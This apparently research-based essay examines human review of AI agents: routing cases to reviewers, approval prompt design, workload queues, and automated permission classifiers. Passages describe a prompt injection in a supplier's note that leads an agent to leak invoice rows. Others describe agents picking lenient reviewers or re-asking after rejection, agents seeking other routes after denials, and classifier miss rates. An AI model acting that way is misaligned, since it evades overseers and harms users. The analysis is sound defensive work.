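Neither guarantee ensures that the deployer has enough data, that next year's cases will resemble last year's or that the reviewers will stay as good as they were. The guarantees are also relative to the people available. If three reviewers all tend to miss altered bank details, the system can at best find the one who misses the fewest.

The best person may also depend on what information that person gets. Suppose that consulting a supplier register for $5 raised the generalist's performance to the specialist's level. For a $10,000 error, the generalist would then cost $69.40 in total, compared with $89.40 for a specialist who gains nothing from the register. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that choose the person and the information together. It proves that one natural way to train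 such a system, multiplying a loss for each of the two decisions, can select the wrong person. In its example, the first expert costs 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, while the second costs 0.20 either way. The first expert without the information is the best choice, but the multiplied loss favours the second because it counts the 0.90 against the first expert, even though nobody would use that option.

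### Sharing out the work

A rule that picks the best person for each case separately can send everything to one reviewer. If that reviewer's time is limited, the deployer has to compare people across cases. Suppose a senior accountant is wrong on 1 per cent of invoices and 2 per cent of contracts, and a junior is wrong on 2 per cent of invoices and 10 per cent of contracts. One invoice and one contract are waiting, and each accountant has time for one. If the senior takes the invoice, the expected number of errors is 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11. If she takes the contract, it is 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04. She should therefore take the contract, even though she is more accurate on invoices, because the junior is much more likely to get the contract wrong.

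*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a system that makes this comparison for a whole batch of cases, such as a day's work. One model estimates how likely each case is to be fraud. A second takes the case and the identity of a reviewer, and estimates how likely that reviewer is to be right. A solver then searches for the assignment with the most expected correct decisions, weighted by their cost, within everyone's workload limit. The deployer sets the limits at run time, so the system can handle someone's day off without retraining. The second model learns from the whole team's history at once, so it needs only one reviewer's answer per past case.

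DeCCaF was tested on synthetic bank account applications, 1.1 per cent of them fraudulent, that were modelled on real ones. Software flagged the suspicious applications, and DeCCaF divided these between nine simulated fraud analysts and an automated classifier, giving each about a tenth. Each analyst had a history of about 2,900 decisions. The six scenarios combined two flagging rates with three ratios between the cost of a false alarm and the cost of a missed fraud.

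In one scenario, a missed fraud cost 1 and a false alarm 0.057. The cost per 100 flagged applications was 4.79 when the bank rejected them all, 4.58 when the classifier decided alone and 4.0 when cases were assigned at random. An earlier method, which trains a separate model for each analyst and moves to the next best when the first choice has no capacity left, lowered this to 3.63. DeCCaF lowered it to 3.40. DeCCaF clearly beat the earlier method in five of the six scenarios, and Alves and colleagues put its average saving at 8.4 per cent.

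In the sixth scenario, DeCCaF did no better than random assignment, and the earlier method lost narrowly to random assignment in two scenarios. Where false alarms carried the smallest penalty, DeCCaF's predictions of which analyst decisions would be right were worse than chance, so any improvement there probably came from choosing which cases to leave to the classifier. The simulated analysts' errors also followed a formula, and real analysts may be less predictable. A deployer should compare any learned assignment with a random one before adopting it.

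Workload limits also weaken the case for training the answering model and the deferral rule together. Joint training can fit the model less closely to the cases it is likely to hand over, which is how Mozannar and Sontag's system gained accuracy. Alves and colleagues point out that such a model will do badly on those cases if the expert is absent and it has to answer them, so they train the model and the rule separately.

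### When skills and working hours change

Reviewers join, leave, get tired and learn, so estimates from last year's data go out of date. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that keeps learning while in use. The system either answers each case itself or sends it to one of the reviewers then available. It then receives feedback on whether that choice was right, but not on what would have happened if it had chosen someone else.

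To avoid settling on a favourite too early, the system sometimes chooses at random. Under one schedule in the paper, the rate of random choices falls to 10 per cent by the thousandth case and 1 per cent by the millionth. Dang and colleagues prove that the average extra cost per case, compared with the best fixed rule chosen in hindsight, shrinks towards zero. Halving their general bound on this extra cost takes eight times as many cases. The proof assumes that a single linear scoring rule can do as well as rules tailored to each case, which a deployer cannot take for granted.

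In the hardest reported test, the system sorted 100,000 news stories into four categories with help from three simulated experts. Each expert at first knew two categories perfectly and guessed on the rest. During the test, the experts' knowledge switched to the other two categories, and their availability changed. The system kept getting accurate answers from the experts it asked, but it had chosen at random in about half of the first 400 cases.

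Choosing a reviewer at random would be hard to accept for $10,000 payments, since it can send a real case to someone the system has good reason to avoid. A deployer could restrict random choices to people who have passed a basic test, or to cases where an error would do little harm. The method also requires finding out whether each answer was right. May Mobility uses a simpler check for day-to-day changes in reviewers' condition. Its letter, released with Interiano's, says that remote assistants answer questions about rest and sobriety before every shift, and that site managers assess whether they are fit to work.

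### Estimating skill without an answer key

For many decisions, nobody knows which past answers were right. Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) shows how to estimate people's error rates from the pattern of their disagreements.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each judge the same 100 proposals, half of which are wrong. For simplicity, assume that each reviewer is as accurate on right proposals as on wrong ones. All three agree on 44 proposals. Ana disagrees with the other two on 12, Ben on 14 and Cara on 30.

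The method can start by treating the majority as correct. This gives Ana an accuracy of 88 per cent, Ben 86 and Cara 70. The next step uses these figures to reconsider each disagreement. When Ben and Cara outvote Ana, there are two possibilities:

Ana is right and the others are wrong: 0.88 × 0.14 × 0.30 = 0.037

Ana is wrong and the others are right: 0.12 × 0.86 × 0.70 = 0.072

Ana therefore has about a 34 per cent chance of being right, whereas the majority vote counted her as wrong. The method does the same calculation for the other patterns, then counts each judgement as partly right and partly wrong according to these probabilities. The new accuracies are 86, 84 and 63 per cent. Repeating the two steps until the numbers stop changing gives 90, 80 and 60 per cent. With those accuracies, Ana is right 60 per cent of the time when Ben and Cara outvote her, so following her on these 12 proposals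 is better than following the majority.

The full method estimates each person's catch rate and false override rate separately, as the cost rule requires. Estimating them takes many more cases when errors are rare. At an agent error rate of 3 per cent, 100 proposals would contain only about three wrong ones.

The method's main weakness is its assumption that people make mistakes independently. Suppose Ben and Cara both accept whatever the agent suggests, and the agent is right 70 per cent of the time. Ana works independently and is right 90 per cent of the time. Out of 100 proposals, all three then agree on 66 and Ana is alone on the other 34. The method's estimates would be 100 per cent accuracy for Ben and Cara and only 66 per cent for Ana. Automation bias makes this a realistic danger. The deployer can reduce it by collecting judgements before the reviewers see the agent's proposal, and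 by including some cases with known answers.

### Records, credentials and ratings

A reviewer's measured record on similar cases is the most direct evidence of their skill, but it can mislead if reviewers handle different work. In the example below, the second reviewer is better at finding both obvious and subtle errors, yet has the worse overall record because most of their cases were hard.

| Reviewer | Obvious errors caught | Subtle errors caught | All errors caught |
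|---|---|---|---|
| First | 76 of 80 (95%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 82 of 100 |
| Second | 20 of 20 (100%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 68 of 100 |

A good routing system makes this worse, because it gives the hardest cases to the best people. Alves and colleagues warn that this could unfairly damage skilled analysts' performance reviews. They suggest occasionally giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which would also provide fresh data for the system.

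A reviewer's record also takes a long time to build. If 3 per cent of proposals are wrong, a reviewer sees ten wrong ones in about 330 cases. A reviewer who catches nine of those ten could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 55 to nearly 100 per cent.

Credentials are easy to check and are available before a person has reviewed anything. They help exclude people who lack basic knowledge, and the law requires them for some work. But a professional licence may be years old, and it is weak evidence of how often its holder catches this agent's mistakes. Credentials are therefore better for deciding who may join the pool of reviewers than for ranking the people in it.

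Reputation scores, such as star ratings, often measure whether the customer was happy. A reviewer who approves everything within a minute keeps customers happy until an error surfaces, and by then they have already left a rating. A reviewer who blocks a payment that turns out to be fine may get a complaint. Reviewers can also protect a high score by turning down difficult cases. Ratings may show who is punctual, which matters for scheduling, but they should not replace a catch rate.

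### The Senate inquiry into remote assistance

Senator Markey's inquiry into driverless cars shows what outsiders can learn about a company's choice of reviewers. In February 2026 he asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox 14 questions, including where their remote assistants work, what licences the assistants hold and how long messages take to reach them.

Only Waymo used overseas assistants, who were in the Philippines. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, messages took an average of 250 milliseconds one way for Waymo's overseas assistants and 150 for those in the United States. The job also varied between companies. Tesla's staff can take control and drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, whereas Aurora's can only give information and advice. Driving remotely takes different skills than answering a question about a picture, and it needs a faster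 connection.

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it acknowledges that no research has established a dangerous delay for remote assistance. An extra tenth of a second probably matters little when a stationary car sends a yes-or-no question and a person needs several seconds to look and reply, but it could matter more if the car is moving.

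Aurora's hiring rules rely heavily on credentials. Interiano says that the company's specialists need a US driving licence, at least five years of driving history and a clean record, and then have to pass Aurora's own training. Aurora also tracks their performance, but the letter gives no results. Waymo matches some cases to reviewers by type. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a specially trained team in the United States responds to collisions, deals with the police and coordinates towing.

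When it published the report in March, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) said he had written to the head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. He asked the agency to investigate the industry's use of remote assistants. Markey's concern about foreign licences is reasonable, since road rules differ between countries. But a regulator would learn more from how often assistants answer each type of question correctly.

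### Hiring reviewers on an open marketplace

An agent with access to RentAHuman, a marketplace where software can hire people, can choose from a much larger pool than any company's staff. Two weeks after its launch in February 2026, the site claimed 539,000 registered workers. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), the preprint that Zhu and Cai discuss, Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 tasks publicly visible on the site on 20 February. The tasks offered a median payment of $25 per worker.

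They used the account identifiers to see how each task had reached the site. People using the website posted 204 tasks, and the other 99 came through programmatic channels, 52 with a software access key and 47 through the Model Context Protocol. People can use those channels too, so autonomous agents did not necessarily post all 99. The count would also miss any automated use of the ordinary website.

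The researchers then independently judged whether each task raised a security concern, and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). Seven simple screening rules, applied afterwards, flagged 52 tasks, and the researchers considered only one of them harmless. The total number of abusive tasks is less certain, because the categories of abuse add up to 35 tasks while the test of the screening rules counts 51. The sample also covers a new site's first two weeks, when much of the activity may have come from curiosity and experiments.

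Mehta and Deshkumar say that worker profiles show identity badges, skills, locations, hourly rates and payment addresses. An identity badge can confirm who someone is, but none of these details measures how many of an agent's errors that person would catch, which a deployer needs to know. In the example with a $10,000 error, a stranger who charged $25 and had the same false override rate as the specialist would need to catch more than 85 per cent of wrong proposals to be a better choice.

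Workers know even less about who posts the tasks. The site labelled 300 of the 303 task posters as human, including all 99 that used programmatic channels. A worker who doesn't know that software chose the task may also not realise that nobody else is checking what the task is for. A deployer who wants to use such a marketplace should test workers first and admit only those who pass, which amounts to building an ordinary pool of reviewers.

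### When nobody qualified is free

If the specialist is busy, the agent can often wait. When an error would cost $10,000, asking the generalist now costs $183.50 and asking the specialist costs $89.40, so waiting is worthwhile if the delay costs less than the $94.10 difference. If each hour of delay costs $20, the agent should wait up to about 4 hours and 40 minutes.

When waiting costs more, the agent may be able to take a step it can undo, such as reserving a new flight before cancelling the old one or preparing a payment without sending it. It can also ask the generalist only whether to block the action. If a wrongly blocked action costs $500, as assumed earlier, and a correctly blocked one costs nothing, the expected cost falls from $183.50 to about $137. The specialist can review the blocked cases later.

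If neither option is available, the agent should normally stop. Aurora's trucks do this when a request for help goes unanswered, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Several other companies told Markey's office that their vehicles do something similar. His office objects that this assumes the vehicle can leave the road safely without the guidance it requested.

Stopping can also cause harm. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* describes hundreds of Waymo cars stalling in intersections during a blackout in San Francisco and blocking emergency vehicles. In Austin, a police officer responding to a mass shooting had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo. The deployer should decide in advance what a safe stop is for each type of task and who will respond when an agent stops. It should also plan for many agents needing help at once, since a power cut or software fault can stop a whole fleet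 when only a few people are on duty.

Whatever the fallback is, silence should not count as approval. If an agent may proceed when nobody answers within ten minutes, it is most likely to act without review when reviewers are busiest.

### Why the agent should not choose who judges it

An agent that picks its own reviewer may learn to pick a lenient one. Suppose a lenient reviewer charges $15 per case, catches only 10 per cent of wrong proposals and never rejects a correct one. This reviewer approves 99.7 per cent of the agent's proposals, while the specialist approves 97.1 per cent. If the agent's developer counts approvals as successes, the lenient reviewer looks better. But if an uncaught error costs $10,000, the lenient reviewer's expected cost is $285 per case, more than three times the specialist's $89.40.

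A routing system is supposed to learn which reviewers are likely to be right. If the deployer has no independent record of which decisions were right and uses approvals instead, the system learns which reviewers are likely to agree with the agent. Payment adds to the problem on a marketplace where the agent selects the reviewer and releases the payment, because a reviewer who wants more work has a reason not to reject too often.

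Asking again after a rejection has a similar effect. If the agent can take a rejected proposal to a second specialist and then a third, and the three make mistakes independently, the chance that all of them reject a wrong proposal is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73 per cent. For three generalists it is only 22 per cent. This was one of the flaws in the accountant's case, where the rejected payment went to a colleague.

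The deployer can prevent most of this by not letting the agent make the final choice of reviewer. The agent may report the subject and urgency of a case, but separate software should select a reviewer from an approved list, at random among those who are similarly qualified and available. A rejection should stand unless it is reversed by someone with more authority who has seen the original reason for it. Random selection may be slightly less accurate than always choosing the best match, but it stops the agent from favouring any reviewer and makes the reviewers' records easier to compare.

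The agent could still influence the choice of reviewer by describing a difficult contract dispute as a routine invoice. The routing software should therefore take the amount, the type of action and the accounts involved directly from the system's records wherever it can.

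## Presenting the case and limiting the reviewer's load

The right reviewer can still decide a case wrongly if the request leaves out something important or arrives with too many others. A deployer has to solve these problems together, because a fuller request takes longer to read.

### What a request should contain

Agents often ask for approval by showing the command they intend to run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that approval prompts gave users too little information in 31 of them. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the script to run.

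An approval prompt can fully describe an agent's next step without showing the reviewer why it is a problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks harmless. A reviewer can spot the problem only by tracing the file to its source and comparing it with the user's original instruction.

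Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
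| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen quoted the user's restriction word for word and named the file and recipient. A short statement just above the buttons explained that the file came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Volunteers could open the log entries that supported it. The screen didn't show whether the action broke the rules, so volunteers still had to decide that themselves.

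Most of the improvement came from adding facts, and the benefit of arranging them well is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the consequence screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95 per cent credible interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 requests with either screen.

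Volunteers also blocked more safe requests as the screens became fuller, but a fuller screen can still reduce losses overall. Suppose, as before, that 3 per cent of proposals are wrong, that a wrong action costs $10,000 and that a wrongly blocked one costs $500. At the rates in the table, the short description prevents $135 of loss per case and causes $40, a net gain of $95 before the cost of the review. The consequence screen prevents $228 and causes $69, a net gain of $159. These figures probably overstate the gains from both screens, since people who seldom meet an unsafe request are likely to catch fewer of them.

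A request should also tell the reviewer whether the action can be undone. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that permission prompts show this. The request should include evidence for and against the action, preferably from the system's records. A persuasive case for the action may do harm. In exploratory results from *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations from a language model led people to rely more on an AI's predictions, and much of the increase was in reliance on wrong predictions.

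The reviewer needs to know what the agent has not established. The software behind Hossain and colleagues' screen reports missing evidence as "unknown" so that reviewers don't mistake it for safety. Even so, in a separate test the software missed about 11 per cent of 120 violations, and the consequence statement would not show these to a reviewer. The request should therefore link to the full record.

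Finally, the reviewer needs to be able to refuse, say that they can't tell, or pass the case to someone else. An unsure reviewer who can only answer "yes" or "no" has to guess.

The Austin car's question, "is this a school bus with active signals?", included little of this. A fuller request could look like the one below.

| Part of the request | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Drive past the large vehicle stopped on the other side of the road. |
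| If this is wrong | The car illegally passes a school bus and could hit a child. Nobody can undo this. |
| If the car waits | An empty car arrives late. |
| Evidence for waiting | The vehicle may be a school bus. Watch the live video for red lights and stop arms. |
| Evidence for driving on | Three other vehicles have passed it. |
| Not known | Whether it is a school bus, and whether its signals are on. |
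| Possible answers | Keep waiting / Signals are off, drive on / Not a school bus, drive on / Can't tell, keep waiting / Ask a supervisor |

The original question combined two facts, so "No" could have meant either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that it was a school bus with its signals off. In the new version, the assistant must choose which is true before the car may move, and can leave the car where it is if unsure. The live video matters because a still picture can capture a flashing light between flashes. Other drivers' behavior is poor evidence because they may be breaking the law, but the assistant will probably see it anyway.

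No test shows that this wording would have changed the answer. The NTSB has not reported what the assistant could see, and someone with a misleading picture could still choose the wrong option. The wording would at least give investigators a better record of what the assistant believed.

The reviewer's answer also has to control what the agent does next. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that an agent can still carry out a rejected action if the review is purely advisory. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another route after a denial, so a refusal that covers only one command may be too narrow. If the reviewer refuses to let the agent send report.csv, the block should also apply to a copy of the file under another name.

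### Whether the reviewer should judge first

Most approval screens show the agent's proposal straight away. Asking for the reviewer's own judgement before showing the proposal should make the reviewer less likely to adopt the agent's mistakes.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of showing an AI's suggestions to 19 veterinary radiologists, who each looked for 33 possible findings in 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw the suggestions from the start. The other recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing them and could then revise it.

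On findings that radiologists tend to agree about, those who judged first were right 66 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62 per cent for the other group. When the AI was right, they did slightly worse, at 94 per cent compared with 96. When their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, they changed it only about 5 per cent of the time. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

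If the study's figures are taken at face value, judging first gains 4 points when the AI is wrong and loses 2 when it is right. If all errors cost the same, judging first is better only when the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. But if a missed error costs $10,000 and a wrongly blocked action costs $500, it is better once the AI is wrong more than about 2.4 per cent of the time. The study tested X-ray reading and was too small to measure these differences precisely. Still, the calculation shows that the order with the higher average accuracy can also have the higher total cost of errors.

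A trial with doctors also found little difference in overall accuracy between seeing the AI's opinion first and seeing it second. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American clinicians written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent on average, those who saw it second scored 82, and those working without AI scored 75. The difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant, nor was the difference in their time per case (631 seconds with the AI first and 688 with it second). However, the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

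Seeing a good model's answer early is likely to help, and the model in this trial scored at least as high alone as either group did. The trial didn't include deliberately wrong advice, so it didn't measure how many errors clinicians would catch with each order. Clinicians who judged first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case, and the researchers saw signs that the model's supposedly independent opinion then followed the clinician's. A deployer could easily repeat this flaw, so the software should record the model's answer before giving the model the reviewer's.

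Similar accuracy can also hide a change in the kind of errors people make. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some had no AI, some received a recommendation that was right 70 per cent of the time, and some could explore the evidence with AI tools but got no recommendation. Benk and Miller measured how much evidence people required before they accepted a theme, using

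c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of true themes a person accepts, F is the share of false themes they accept, and Z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A lower c means that the person accepts on weaker evidence. Someone who accepts 50 per cent of true themes and 5 per cent of false ones has a c of 0.82. Someone who accepts 60 per cent of true themes and 8 per cent of false ones is about equally good at telling true from false, but has a c of 0.58.

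Compared with having no AI, a recommendation lowered people's decision standard (c) by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same standard as those without AI. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, and knowing more about the task did not protect people from lowering their standard. For someone reviewing an agent's actions, a lower standard would mean approving more bad ones.

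Exploring the evidence gave people this protection but took longer, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for those who had only a recommendation. If a $40 review took proportionately longer, it would cost about $67. If 3 per cent of cases contained an error and each error cost $10,000, the slower method would have to raise the share of errors caught by 9 percentage points to cover its extra cost.

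Asking reviewers to judge before they see the agent's answer therefore makes most sense when a missed error does much more harm than a needless block and the reviewer can quickly form a view from the evidence. It suits long tasks badly, because the reviewer would have to do most of the agent's work. A possible compromise is to ask the reviewer first for the one fact that decides the case. For example, an accountant could type the supplier's account number from the register before seeing the number in the proposed payment. None of these experiments tested that shortcut, but it makes copying the agent's answer harder and adds only a few seconds.

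### When nobody answers

If the reviewer does not reply, the default should be that the action does not go ahead. The request should include this default and the consequences of delay. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar default for a mode in which software, instead of the user, approves Claude Code's actions. After the software has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code stops and asks a person. If it has no way to ask, the run ends.

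Stopping protects against a bad action but doesn't get the work done, so the deployer should also set a time after which the request goes to a second person. That person should be as well qualified as the first and see the same evidence. The first request should then close, or the agent could receive two conflicting answers and act on the more convenient one. Passing on an unanswered request is different from asking again after a refusal, which lets the agent try reviewers until one approves.

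A request also needs an expiry time. Permission to drive past a bus is no longer valid a minute later if children have started to cross, and a supplier's price may change overnight. For the same reason, Hossain and colleagues tie each approval to the details the reviewer saw and require a new check if those details change. An expired request should return to the agent marked as unanswered, and the agent can then ask again with current evidence.

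The case for these defaults rests on reasoning about costs, not experiments. The right time limits depend on how quickly reviewers normally answer, which depends on how many requests they get.

### Approval fatigue and automated review

Claude Code users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. The figure doesn't prove that they approve carelessly, since most of the actions may have been fine. But Anthropic says that repeated prompts lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, actions had gone through automatically, in some cases because the user had switched off prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session.

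Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when they were short of time. A long run of approvals is therefore a poor reason to give an agent more freedom, because the user may have been too tired to review the requests carefully.

The simplest way to reduce the number of prompts is to sort actions before anyone sees them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that always blocks some dangerous actions, always allows some low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. The gate sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it. But *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which evaluated five commercial agents, found that often the only alternative to frequent prompts was to have a language model approve actions, and users had little or no control over that model.

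Claude Code's auto mode combines fixed rules with such a model. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the current project without a check, since users can review and reverse the edits. A language-model classifier checks most of the riskier actions. A quick first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage re-examines them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations cannot influence its decision. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier was worse at catching actions the user had not authorised when it also received the agent's messages and tool output.

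| Anthropic's test | Error measured | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's wishes | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17 per cent figure is the most relevant to everyday use but also the least certain. It represents 9 of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic took these actions from sessions where an employee had refused them or someone had flagged them later. The test therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder for the classifier to detect too.

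In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to tidy up a code change, for example, has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Ambiguous instructions also cause problems for other systems. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some cases they should have escalated.

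An automated reviewer can still be good value. Suppose again that 3 per cent of proposals are wrong, that a wrong action costs $10,000 and that a wrongly blocked one costs $500. With a catch rate of 83 per cent, a false override rate of 0.4 per cent and almost no fee, the classifier would save about $247 per case, compared with about $229 for the qualified reviewer after the $40 fee. This comparison overstates the classifier's value, because the classifier checks whether the user authorised an action and may miss other mistakes. For example, it could approve a payment to a fraudster's account if the user had asked for the payment. Anthropic says that auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. But it can take over many of the checks that people already make badly.

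### How developers keep up

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) gives some idea of how people cope with the rest. The researchers interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

They did much of their oversight before the agent began. They set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete, and agreed a plan with it. They also split large jobs into pieces small enough to check. They reviewed the finished work but rarely watched the agent while it was running, perhaps because the pieces were small.

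Reviewing was hard because the developers had not written the code and there was so much of it. When an agent fixed one problem, some felt they had to reread everything in case it had changed something else. One developer still approved serious software line by line, but others relied on shortcuts. They checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, or skimmed the results for anything odd. When they didn't know a subject, they tended to trust the agent. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding it "looked legit".

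A well-designed request could make some of these shortcuts safer by marking where the agent departed from the plan, indicating whether the agent also wrote the tests, and showing only the changes since the last review. It would do little to help a developer who doesn't know Go review Go code, so that code needs a different reviewer.

The study can't show how common these habits are, because Dhanorkar and colleagues found participants through professional contacts and most worked at well-funded companies. Agents and working practices have also changed since the summer of 2025. But the participants were experienced and used agents regularly, and other users are unlikely to find reviewing easier.

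### Why a small increase in work can cause a long wait

Suppose that a reviewer needs an average of 3 minutes per case and can therefore handle 20 an hour. Cases arrive at random, and review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are long. If ρ is the share of the reviewer's time that is busy, the average wait before a review begins is

mean wait = 3 minutes × ρ / (1 − ρ)

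| Cases per hour | Share of time busy (ρ) | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60% | 4.5 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 12 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 57 minutes |

Increasing a reviewer's load from 12 cases an hour to 18 adds 50% more work but makes the wait six times as long. A busy reviewer has few gaps to clear a backlog, so every burst of arrivals or slow case delays the cases behind it. At 20 cases an hour, the queue keeps growing on average.

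The number of cases arriving each hour determines which time limits are realistic. If the agent stops waiting for a review after 10 minutes, about 26 per cent of reviews would finish too late at 12 cases an hour, and about 72 per cent at 18 an hour. These figures ignore the time saved when expired cases leave the queue. A limit that worked in a quiet trial could send most cases to the second person once the system is busy.

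Better requests can also lengthen the queue. If the median times in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were averages and 90 requests arrived each hour, the mean wait would be about 11 seconds with the short description and 2 minutes 42 seconds with the consequence screen. The consequence screen is worth having, but the deployer may need to reduce the number of requests to offset the longer wait.

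At 18 cases an hour, removing a third of them as trivial would cut the mean wait from 27 minutes to 4.5. Shortening each review by half a minute would cut it to 7.5 minutes. Adding a second reviewer to the same queue would cut it to about 46 seconds, but each reviewer would be idle more than half the time. Real waits could be longer because requests often come in bursts, such as when one fault stops many agents. Reviewers may also rush or get tired, so the catch rate could fall before the wait becomes long enough to cause concern.

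### Several agents sharing one person

The wait for an answer also matters more for some questions than for others. Wang and colleagues account for this in a model where agents share one person they can ask for missing facts. In each period, an agent can search for a fact itself or do other work, but not both, and it can also send the person a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The model adds a penalty in each period for every unfinished task, with larger penalties for urgent tasks, and it also penalizes searches, questions and answers.

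After asking a person a question, an agent can keep working or searching, and can withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. This option lowers the expected loss from asking early. In one example, it reduced the overall expected loss from 3.60 to 3.55, but raised the chance that the person had to answer from 50 to 75 per cent. An agent that asks more often may therefore still be using the person's time well.

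Wang and colleagues prove that no urgency score based only on a question's own task always gives the best order when the highest-scoring questions are answered first. In their example, the person is always available, asking and answering carry a total penalty of 0.10, and one search settles whether the records contain the fact.

| Task | Cost per period until finished | Chance that a search finds the fact |
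|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

Suppose first that only A and B are waiting. The other agent searches while the person answers one. If the person starts with A, there is a 90 per cent chance that B still needs an answer in the next period, at a cost of 1.10. If the person starts with B, there is a 25 per cent chance that A still needs one, at a cost of 4.10. The expected extra costs are 0.99 and about 1.03, so A should go first.

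Adding C, which only the person can resolve, changes the best order. If the person starts with A, B will probably still need help, and C will have to wait behind it. If the person starts with B, A will probably find its own fact, leaving the person free for C. The total expected loss is 7.65 with A first and 7.36 with B first, so B should now go first. Nothing about A or B has changed, so their scores would stay the same and give the wrong order in one of the two situations.

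Calculating the best order exactly soon becomes impractical as tasks are added. Wang and colleagues' pairwise policy instead solves the problem for each task alone and for each pair, then combines the results:

estimated total cost = sum of the costs of each task alone + sum of the extra costs of sharing for each pair

The extra loss for a pair of tasks is their total loss when they share the person, minus their total loss if each had its own person. For example, suppose two agents can only wait for a person who is available half of the time. If delay adds a loss of 4 per period for one agent and 1 for the other, the person should answer the more urgent one first. The other then waits two more periods on average, so the extra loss is 2. In each period, the policy chooses the searches, work and questions with the lowest sum of immediate loss and estimated future loss.

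In the 864 synthetic cases, with three or four tasks each, the policy's cost was on average 0.07 per cent above the best possible, and 1.87 per cent above in the worst case. Its average saving was 18 per cent over always asking the most urgent question, and larger over the other two common rules.

Most of that saving came from choosing well between searching and asking for each task. A policy that did this but ignored the fact that the tasks shared one person had only about 1 per cent higher costs on average. Coordination mattered more with larger groups. In simulations, the pairwise policy's costs were 2.3 per cent lower than the simpler policy's with four tasks and 12.1 per cent lower with 48. A deployer with a few agents may therefore need only a good rule for each agent, while one with dozens has more reason to manage their questions centrally.

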